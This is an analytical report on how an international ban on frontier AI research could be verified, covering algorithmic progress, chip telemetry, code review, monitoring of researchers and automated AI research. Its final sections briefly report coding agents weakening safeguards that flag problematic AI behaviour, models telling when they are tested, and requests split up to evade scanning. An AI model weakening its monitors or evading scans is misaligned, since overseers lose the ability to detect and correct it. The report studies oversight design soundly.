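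Like the earlier estimates of the transformer's advantage, the 88% depends on a long extrapolation, so a small error in the slope of the LSTM line would change the figure a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25% in each direction, the two algorithmic changes still accounted for most of the gain. Their experiments don't cover improvements in data or the recent advances in reasoning.

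*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) looks for improvements that would still help under a freeze on hardware. It calls an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high levels of computation, and compute-dependent if its main benefit appears only at high levels. From published results, it estimates gains of 20× to 50× for the transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts, and classes both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances were smaller. Rotary position embedding, a method of encoding word order, gave 1.7×, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, gave about the same.

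They also trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of 3.5× in the smaller model, equal to a little over a year of progress at 3× a year, but only 1.8× in the larger one. This is some evidence against the claim that these methods work equally well at every scale, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and left the larger one almost unchanged. A researcher who had tested them only on the smaller model would probably have dropped them.

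### Cheap to discover, expensive to use

Barnett expects limits on computing power to slow algorithmic progress only slightly, while Gundlach and colleagues think such limits may slow it substantially. Both can be partly right, because discovering a method and benefiting from it take different amounts of computation.

The transformer is the clearest example. Its inventors trained their models on a machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. By the estimate above, the transformer later accounted for 72% of the decade's gains, but only because companies used it in ever larger training runs. A ban on large runs would have prevented most of those gains, but it would not have stopped the invention.

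The transformer's inventors did not need a huge run to see that it was promising. Even at the smallest scale that Gundlach and colleagues tested, it was several times more efficient than the LSTM. By contrast, the mistake that Chinchilla corrected was hard to see in small runs, and the researchers used about 2,600 times as much computation as the transformer's inventors had. So some discoveries that depend on scale can be made with little computation, but others can't, and nobody can tell in advance which kind the next one will be.

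This is of limited help to inspectors, because "large scale" in these studies is small by the treaty's standards. The 88% figure applies at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in about 24 days. A secret group could therefore check whether a new method still worked at the scale of a typical notable model of 2023, but not at 10^25 FLOP or more, where companies train their best models. As Scher argues, researchers who want to improve on the best models would need more chips for that, which would make them easier to detect.

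### Do experiments limit the pace of research?

A secret group would have far fewer chips than a leading company, but it might have very good researchers. How much it could achieve depends on whether those researchers can make up for the experiments it lacks the chips to run. Economists and AI researchers have argued over nearly the same question because they want to know whether automated researchers could speed up AI progress without more chips.

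Economists describe the trade-off between computation and researchers with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other. If it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back the whole process. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using much more computation per employee, the two inputs are probably substitutes.

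The first model gave σ = 2.58, which implies that computing power and researchers easily substitute for each other. The second assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those experiments became more expensive as the runs grew, and the estimate fell to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

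The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computation for research as for training. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the case for a bottleneck and then argues against it. The argument uses a standard formula for output Y from computation K and labour L:

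Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on computation, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ. When ρ is negative, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so output cannot exceed α^(1/ρ)·K. Studies of American manufacturing suggest a ρ of about −0.4. With α at one half, an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI. Researchers can learn from smaller experiments, design them better and stop them early. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. And some routes to better AI, such as building software tools around an existing model, need few large experiments. The most persuasive argument is that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. That number fell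 because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Forethought's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0.

The same formula gives a rough idea of a ban's effect. Suppose a secret group has as many good researchers as a leading company but a hundredth of its computation, with α still at one half. Under Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, the group would work at about 35% of the company's pace. Under the manufacturing figure it would work at about 4%, and if experiments and researchers can't replace each other at all, 1%. A group with sixteen chips would have much less than a hundredth of a leading company's computation, so the estimates would differ even more. The formula is also unreliable for differences this large, because the studies behind it usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold.

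Work from 2026 has not settled this question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computation for experiments and computation for training as separate possible bottlenecks. The distinction matters for a ban because a secret group might have enough chips to find a better method but too few to build a powerful model with it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed. They think the main question is whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. To help answer it, they want companies to report how they divide their research spending.

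Chan and colleagues also point out that estimates of the returns to research have the same weakness as the historical rates of algorithmic progress. They come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips.

### What can monitored chips reveal?

Under the agreement, almost all large clusters would be in monitored facilities. Inspectors there could first try to tell whether the chips are doing training or inference. Training repeatedly runs the model to make predictions, measures the errors and updates the model's parameters. Inference doesn't update the parameters, and this difference shows up in how a chip uses power and memory.

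*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects whether a chip is training a model. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, which reveal nothing about the model or its data. In 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the software was 98.2% accurate. When the operator used a type of disguise that was new to the software, average accuracy was still above 90%, but it was much lower for the hardest cases. About 3% of lawful runs set off a false alarm, or around 300 at a site with 10,000 such runs. An operator who owns the chips might also falsify the readings unless the hardware prevents it.

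Measuring electricity from outside avoids that last problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when nobody was trying to hide anything. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked at the power use of a whole facility. In simulations, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the best disguise they tried, they still caught at least 87% of runs over a day, and in small-scale training the disguise required about two to four times as much computation for the same result. Nobody has yet shown that such measurements work in a real data centre with a hostile operator.

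These methods would help to enforce the limits on training, but they are much less useful against forbidden research. A power meter can show that a chip is training a model, but not whether the training uses an existing optimiser or a new one. Since the agreement allows small training runs without approval, a forbidden experiment could look just like a lawful one.

### Reading the code

To find new methods, inspectors would have to examine the training code itself. Scher and colleagues set out a procedure for every run above 10^22 FLOP, which would work roughly as follows:

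1. The developer submits all the code and training data, with an estimate of the operations the run will take.
2. Staff of the treaty body study the material at the site or over a secure connection. The system logs what they open, and they may not take any data or storage devices away.
3. The inspectors check the code against the approved list and decide whether the run may start.
4. During training, the developer may make only small changes that the treaty body has approved in advance, and must hand over saved copies of the model on request.

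Scher suggests that software could do most of the comparison, so that fewer people see a company's secrets. The reviewer would check whether each method was known before the ban or is irrelevant to frontier AI. If the reviewer found any other method, investigators could ask who developed it and on which chips.

Suppose a group uses eight hidden H100s to discover a much better optimiser, then wants to use it in a run of 5×10^23 FLOP. The run would take about five years on the group's own chips. A large monitored cluster could finish it in days, but the inspectors would find an optimiser that is not on the list. To benefit from the discovery on that cluster, the group would have to risk exposure, so the review makes the research less valuable even if the original work goes undetected.

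Inspecting code would work less well for improvements in data. A team might use a forbidden method to choose or write better training text, then submit the finished text with ordinary code. Scher proposes looking for AI-generated text, but he admits that such improvements could be hard to detect and even to define. Inspectors would also need to be sure that the code they read is the code that runs. If an AI system does the reading, they would have to rely on it to detect disguised methods.

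The review fails completely when a group both makes its discoveries and trains its models on hidden chips. Scher regards secret data centres as the scheme's hardest problem, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. But clusters that small would limit what their owners could build, since even sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP.

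A government could hide more than sixteen chips. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP in one year would take about 800 H100s, which cost roughly $25 million at 2025 prices. If secret research had made training ten times more efficient, 80 chips could produce an equally capable model in a year without inspectors seeing the code.

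## Can researchers be monitored?

Since inspectors probably couldn't find every small cluster of chips, they would also need to track the people who know how to use them. Article IX of the MIRI treaty drafts provides for interviews, employment monitoring and auditors. Whether such checks could work depends partly on how many people they would have to cover.

### How many people?

Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups from public figures:

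| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | The head of Amazon's AGI lab would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Lists of contributors to six models |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Headcounts at ten companies, including TSMC, Nvidia and Samsung |
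| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 4.8 million students of one online course |

These numbers are rough. The lists for the six models, which include GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, add up to 2,708 names. Scher and colleagues raised the total to 5,000 because Anthropic, xAI and others don't publish enough detail. The figure of 150 is one executive's opinion, and it counts people he would trust to run an enormous project, not people who might have a valuable idea. Eight researchers wrote the 2017 transformer paper, and a list of the industry's most trusted project leaders that year might have left most of them out.

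Scher later settled on tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate. If one inspector can conduct and write up 200 interviews a year, interviewing everyone annually would take 25 inspectors for the company staff, 350 for the conference attendees and 50,000 for ten million people with basic knowledge. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has a few hundred inspectors. A treaty body of similar size could just about cover the people who attend AI conferences, but not everyone who could learn the field from a textbook.

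The list would also grow. The halt might last for decades, and universities would keep producing graduates who could teach themselves from old papers. Retired researchers would stay on the list for a long time, because their knowledge would go out of date slowly if hardly anyone was making new discoveries.

Scher is concerned with three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret programme with hidden data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might break the rules, although these companies generally obey the law. Academics or other researchers with few resources might continue the banned work, perhaps for ideological reasons.

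Inspectors supervising the companies could start with the 5,000 technical staff. An intelligence agency looking for a secret state programme should start with the same names, especially the top few hundred, since a state building a frontier model would need experienced people. Conference attendance is a better guide to the academics. But someone working on a completely new approach to AI might not be on any of these lists.

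### Supervising companies

Under Article IX, each government would give a domestic agency the job of staying in touch with researchers in fields close to restricted research, explaining the rules to them and punishing violations. The treaty's Research Controls division would organise the international checks. It could place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, including those that used to develop frontier AI. Scher adds several other checks for such organisations:

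| Check | What it covers | Who runs it | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | Code, experiment logs and research documents | An AI system, with inspectors for difficult cases | Software that scans code for security flaws | Inspectors must be sure that all the code goes through it |
| Resident auditors | Daily work | Treaty body | Resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants since 1978 | Auditors need great expertise |
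| Monitored work devices | Activity on company computers | Company, overseen by inspectors | Corporate security software | Misses personal devices |
| Advance registration | Planned experiments | Treaty body | Approval of medical trials | Relies on accurate plans |
| Review before publication | Finished papers | Treaty body | US secrecy orders on patents | Misses work that nobody submits |
| Signed statements | What staff know about the company's research | At least five employees from different divisions | US executives' certification of accounts | Easy for a determined company to falsify |
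| Records on request | Meeting notes, code changes and chip use | Company | Chemical Weapons Convention | Weaker evidence than a resident auditor provides |

If an engineer at a supervised company thought of a better optimiser, she would have to register an experiment to test it, and the reviewer would probably refuse. If she wrote the code anyway and ran it on the company's chips, the automated review should flag it, and the logs from her work computer would show when she wrote it. If she ran a small test on her own computer at home, none of these checks would record it. Scher therefore suggests that the riskiest organisations could work in secure rooms where personal devices are not allowed. That would make it harder to take code home, but she could still remember the idea.

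In Scher's view, registration mainly prevents people from doing banned research by accident. It also means that if inspectors find a banned experiment that nobody registered, the company can't easily claim it misunderstood the rules.

AI researchers would be harder to monitor than nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. A plant should operate much the same way every day, so an inspector can notice when something changes. At a research company, staff are supposed to try new things, and an auditor would need to understand their work well enough to recognise a banned method. The treaty body would have to recruit such auditors from the same few thousand people it wants to watch. Under the MIRI agreement, Chinese auditors could also work inside OpenAI and American auditors inside DeepSeek, where they would see trade secrets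 and perhaps military secrets.

Automated review would expose fewer secrets, because the software could report only that code contains a new training algorithm, without showing the code to a foreign official. Scher considers automated methods the best way to monitor declared organisations. But the inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its research code, not just the code for its large training runs. No existing product has had to provide that proof when a company was trying to deceive inspectors.

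Inspectors could also test a company's models from time to time. If the models improve while the company's computing power and known methods stay the same, someone may have made a forbidden discovery. Researchers can't yet predict accurately how a model's abilities depend on what goes into training, and some models can tell when they are being tested, so a surprising score would only justify an investigation. Inspectors also couldn't test a secret project's models, because the project would not give them access.

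The ban also covers better AI chips, for which companies are easier to monitor than individuals. Hardware companies employ about a million people, too many to interview. But designers of advanced chips depend on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and only a handful of manufacturers can make the chips. Those companies could refuse work that breaks the rules, and inspectors could measure the performance of the finished chips.

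### Keeping researchers in other jobs

A ban would put many AI researchers out of work, and some might accept illegal jobs. Scher and colleagues' version of Article IX would let the treaty body monitor the employment of people who have worked on restricted topics or who work in neighbouring fields. The version in the book's draft, *Article IX*, would also let it monitor their whereabouts. Employment records show who pays a researcher but little about what the researcher does. They are least trustworthy when the researcher works for a secret state programme, because the state controls the records.

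Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) as a precedent. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists went unpaid for months, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the centre, which opened in Moscow in 1994. Weapons scientists proposed civilian projects, and the centre paid grants directly to those whose projects it accepted. The programme gave them an income and regular contact with foreign colleagues.

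Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published an evaluation of Western aid of this kind in 2005, based on a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. This is encouraging, but the survey didn't measure whether scientists actually took such jobs, and grant recipients may have differed from the others in ways it missed.

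Grants did not guarantee that recipients had given up weapons work. Many kept their old posts and worked on the civilian projects part-time. The money also did not always reach the intended people. In 2007, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reviewed 97 projects from a similar programme at the Department of Energy. More than half of the scientists paid through those projects had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction.

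A similar scheme for AI researchers would be affordable. Paying 5,000 of them $1 million a year each to do other work would cost $5 billion a year, much less than companies now spend on data centres. But unlike the Soviet scientists, most people who can build frontier models can find legal, well-paid work in software, so few would break a ban because they were poor. Money would also do little to dissuade people who believe that superintelligence will save lives, or whose government has ordered them to work on it. The scheme would be most useful for keeping former researchers in contact with the authorities, who would otherwise have little idea where they had gone.

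### Academics and small groups

Academics would not have auditors or monitored computers unless their university counted as a high-risk organisation. Scher expects that if researchers with few resources make any progress, they will do so either slowly, through contributions from many people, or through a completely new approach to AI.

Slow progress by many people is fairly easy to notice, because they have to share results. Some who oppose the ban might even publish openly or organise conferences. The IAEA already collects and analyses scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and a treaty body could do the same with AI papers and public code. A group could avoid this by sharing its work only in private, but it would lose most of the potential contributors it needs.

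Governments could do much of the remaining work through the institutions that pay for research. Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic restrictions could begin with funding and publication. A university could require approval before an AI project starts, much as it does for experiments on human subjects. This would stop a doctoral student who needs a degree and a supervisor, but not a retired programmer living on savings.

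Scher suggests ordinary police methods for people outside any institution. With a warrant, investigators could search a suspect's home, files and computers. Research is difficult, so people usually leave evidence by writing down their ideas and experimental results. Police could also pose as recruiters for a secret project, or as customers who want to rent chips for one. They already use such stings against drug dealers and people who try to buy materials for weapons of mass destruction. Stings only catch people who respond to a stranger, though, and a badly run one might persuade someone to commit a crime they would never otherwise have considered.

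Institutions and police would probably not find a few friends working on an unusual kind of AI with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence agency would probably notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but they acknowledge that work on an alternative to deep learning might involve only a few people and commonly available hardware. Such a group would have no reason to use a monitored data centre or hire anyone from a frontier company.

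### Secret state programmes

When a state runs the programme, the government that should enforce the ban is breaking it. Auditors and code reviews would not help, because they apply only to organisations that have declared themselves. Other governments would first have to discover the programme.

Intelligence agencies would do most of the monitoring, and whistleblowers could provide further leads. Agencies could intercept communications, search financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and talk to people who know the leading researchers. Arms control treaties offer a long precedent for allowing such monitoring. From SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, Washington and Moscow agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring. The MIRI agreement contains the same promise. Scher concedes, though, that AI research seems harder to detect than past weapons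 programmes. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but AI research has little physical presence beyond its chips and data centres.

Agencies may also get clues from the movements of leading researchers, since there are few of them. If forty well-known researchers from one country left their companies and moved to the same town, foreign analysts might well notice. In 1942, a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. But the ban itself would weaken this signal, because once it had ended most publication and closed many laboratories, it would be normal for researchers to stop publishing and change jobs.

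Interviews could fill some of the gap. Inspectors can already interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as can IAEA inspectors looking for undeclared nuclear material. Under the MIRI agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers about their work. The officials could compare the accounts of former colleagues, who would find it hard to keep a false story consistent across dozens of interviews.

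However, the agreement lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview, to guard against misconduct by the foreign officials. A scientist from a secret state programme might then have to answer questions in front of the government that runs it. United Nations weapons inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, when many scientists refused to talk without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room.

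*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that interviews were likely to be effective and had strong precedent. Scher's later catalogue, which lists methods roughly in order of priority, puts interviews below intelligence gathering. Both assessments rest on judgement, since nobody has tested interviews on a secret AI project.

A reliable lie detector would make interviews much more useful. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require polygraph tests for all their staff, but scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening. Even a fairly good test would flag many innocent people, because so few of those tested would be guilty. Suppose ten of the 5,000 company researchers have joined a secret project. A test that catches eight of them and wrongly flags 15% of the others would also flag about 750 innocent people. Scher suggests using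 such weak signals only to decide whom to investigate further.

The agreement allows challenge inspections of buildings that come under suspicion. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would have to accept up to twenty of these inspections a year. But every inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the members of the inspection team.

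The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it, and the inspected country has no right to refuse. But no member has ever requested one, so there is no record of how it works against a state with something to hide. The veto in the MIRI agreement seems a serious weakness, because it protects the two countries most able to run a large secret programme. A refusal would at least give the other side a reason for suspicion, and both countries would still gather their own intelligence.

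### How Biopreparat stayed hidden

The most discouraging precedent is the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons. Soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, which officially did civilian work on vaccines and other biological products but secretly turned anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus into weapons. Biopreparat ran dozens of sites and had tens of thousands of staff, more than 30,000 according to Ken Alibek, its former deputy head.

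Several things helped hide the organisation despite its size. The convention did not provide for inspections, so foreign governments had no right to visit the sites. The cover story was plausible because the same fermentation tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a satellite photograph does not show which. Most employees knew only about their own part of the work, and the security services controlled what they could publish and where they could travel.

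One warning sign came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that believable. The evidence became much stronger in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Russian president Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

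Biopreparat's size did little to expose it. If it had 30,000 staff for the fifteen years before Pasechnik defected, they worked about 450,000 person-years before one of them revealed it. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 150 staff would have only a 0.3% chance of exposure in ten years. That chance would be 28% if its staff were a hundred times as likely to talk, and 96% if they were a thousand times as likely. These estimates are rough, since one case can't establish the true rate, but a small project has far fewer people who might reveal it.

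A secret AI programme would in some respects be harder to hide than Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Advanced AI chips come from a few manufacturers whose output inspectors could count, whereas the Soviet Union could build its own fermentation tanks. The MIRI agreement provides for inspections and interviews, which the Biological Weapons Convention does not. Leading AI researchers are also well known to colleagues abroad, and many have worked for foreign companies, while Biopreparat could recruit young scientists who were unknown outside the country.

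In other respects AI research would be easier to conceal. A data centre has even more legitimate uses than a vaccine factory, and an AI experiment can't cause a nearby anthrax outbreak that would expose it. A state would also need far fewer people. It might eventually train its own staff, as Biopreparat did, and foreign agencies would then have no list of researchers to track.

### Controls that governments already use

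Pasechnik was able to defect because he was on a business trip to Paris. A government that wants to keep its research secret has good reason to restrict such trips, and China already does this with AI researchers. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that by late September officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. It is unclear whether all such families must comply. Both reports rely on anonymous sources.

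Some of China's rules are public. Under measures that took effect on 15 September, the government can bar citizens from leaving the country if they break the rules on importing and exporting technology. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (quoted in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Regulations that took effect in July also restrict sending technical staff abroad, or giving technical guidance across borders, in connection with exports that China prohibits (Yen, *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, 2026).

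The United States has so far paid more attention to vetting. Its export control law already treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, which can require a licence. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that American AI companies could keep recruiting abroad if they vetted staff according to risk. In December, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the NSA was considering security clearances for people who use AI for cryptographic research. This would give the government a formal say in who may work on a particular topic at a private company.

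These measures show that a government can identify important AI researchers in private companies and make them ask permission to travel. That is relevant to Barnett's worry that researchers could move abroad to avoid interviews. But China wants to keep its experts and their knowledge away from rivals, not to stop their work. Tracking a few hundred prominent people is also much easier than finding out what they do in the laboratory.

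Yen considers controls like China's unthinkable in Western democracies, where private researchers are normally free to leave for a better job. He suggests milder conditions for people trained at public expense, such as a waiting period before they join certain employers or a duty to report later jobs. The reporting duty would come close to the employment monitoring in Article IX, but it would not cover anyone trained at private expense.

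Travel limits could make a treaty harder to verify. Under the MIRI agreement, governments would offer asylum to people who reveal violations and to their families, and countries could not punish these people by restricting their movement. That offer is worth much less to a researcher whose spouse and children need permission to leave the country. Controls that help a government track its researchers would also help it stop them from talking to foreign inspectors.

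## What if AI systems do the research?

Travel permits, interviews and employment records control only the research that people do. If AI systems do the research, a project can add researchers by copying a file. The copies need no recruiter, salary or passport, and they have no publications or former colleagues for an intelligence agency to trace. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time a ban takes effect. A secret project needs both human experts and chips today, but it will need only chips once models can do the research themselves.

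A smaller staff also means fewer potential whistleblowers. By the rough estimate based on Biopreparat, a project with 150 staff, each a thousand times as likely to talk as a Biopreparat employee, would have a 96% chance of being exposed within ten years. If AI systems replaced all but ten of the staff, the chance would fall to about 20%.

Automation would help inspectors in one respect, because AI systems are easier to monitor than people. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. A company can record and search every word that a model reads or writes. Models also do much of their reasoning in text, whereas a person can keep an idea in their head. But inspectors would have these records only for models running on chips they know about.

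### How much of the research have companies automated?

AI companies already give much of their research work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents finish researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

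| Task | Period | Success without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to October | 79% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | August to October | 25% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to better ability. The low score for code that runs models matters for a ban because the book's draft treaty would restrict more efficient ways of running them, and agents usually still need a person for that work.

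OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier post in the series, shows how people and agents divide the work. By mid-August, agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning. Still, in a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best agents.

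Agents do better when someone has set a precise goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3×. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52×. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. A covert project would want this kind of improvement. However, code that can be made fifty times faster was not very efficient to begin with, and a frontier company's training code probably has much less room for improvement.

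Anthropic also let a group of agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. Their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, a problem human researchers also have with small experiments.

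Outside evidence supports this. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8×. This was a pilot on a single task, and it compared two AI models, so it did not measure the speedup over working without AI.

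METR has also studied progress at Anthropic as a whole. It concluded that abilities are improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3× to 3×, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts into a 1.7× speedup from AI. Outsiders can't easily check these numbers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. At every company they examined, treaty inspectors would face the same conflict between disclosing evidence and keeping it from other developers.

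OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lifland and colleagues forecast that in 2027 a company's AI systems will be able to do better research on their own than the best human researchers could without AI. Others expect slower progress. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build their own successors), quotes Arun Rao of UCLA, who thinks it "will be a longer journey than Anthropic expects". It also quotes Matthew Barnett, co-founder of MechanizeWork (not the MIRI author), who points to shortages of data and computing power.

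For now, a secret project would still need people to choose its direction and step in when its agents get stuck. It would need fewer people than a year ago, and they could be less experienced at the tasks that agents now do well.

### Results without experiments

A mathematical proof needs no experiment, so a model can write one through inference alone. If the proof is in a formal language, ordinary software can check every step.

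If a model could improve AI algorithms this way, inspectors looking for forbidden training runs would find nothing. The MIRI agreement permits inference, so a power meter would show only permitted use of the chips.

Most machine-learning research requires experiments, because nobody can prove on paper that a new optimiser will produce a better language model. An AI system that can suggest a thousand optimisers in an afternoon still needs chips to test which ones work.

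Some algorithmic research, though, is closer to mathematics. Nine of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list took almost no computation, and most of those nine are of this kind. A model could derive a faster way to do a calculation, prove that it gives the same answer, and in many cases time it on a single chip. So perhaps up to a quarter of the listed innovations are of a kind that models could find with hardly any experiments.

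### What would it take to stop the models?

Software could scan everything that people ask a model to do, and everything the model writes, for signs of banned research. AI companies already scan for other forbidden uses, so Scher expects that scanning for AI research too would be fairly easy. But Scher expects it would be hard to prove to outside inspectors that no use of the model bypasses the scan.

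For the scan to work, inspectors would have to monitor virtually every cluster able to run a capable model, including small ones, because inference takes relatively few chips. The software would also have to detect disguised research. A user could split a research project into small requests that look like ordinary programming, and a request for a faster attention routine might come from a lawful business. The agents may also interfere with the scan. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Any scanning software would have to run where the agents it monitors can't change it.

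A stricter rule would allow monitored chips to run only approved models. Scher leans towards listing approved models rather than banned ones, because it is hard to rule out that an unfamiliar model can do research. Officials would have to establish that each approved model can't do research, even when a user tries hard to get it to do so. Developers can remove relevant training data or train a model to refuse, but these methods are not yet robust. Each chip would also have to provide proof of which model it is running. The nearest precedent is digital rights management, the encryption meant to stop people from copying films and music, and it has a poor record.

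The list would need to exclude every capable model, because people would switch to any that remained available. OpenAI's September post gives an example. In August the company required its Astra model to run in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers made up about 85% of the decline by moving chips to other models. They were training the models, not using them to do research, but a partial list would probably have a similar effect.

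MIRI's own plan may also rule out models it is meant to allow. Barnett would let people keep using existing models because they are not "catastrophically dangerous", but he defines that term to include models that can substantially aid the development of directly harmful ones. If AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic by 1.7×, some existing models may meet his definition. Leaving them off an approved list would be expensive. Coding and agent work has taken Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

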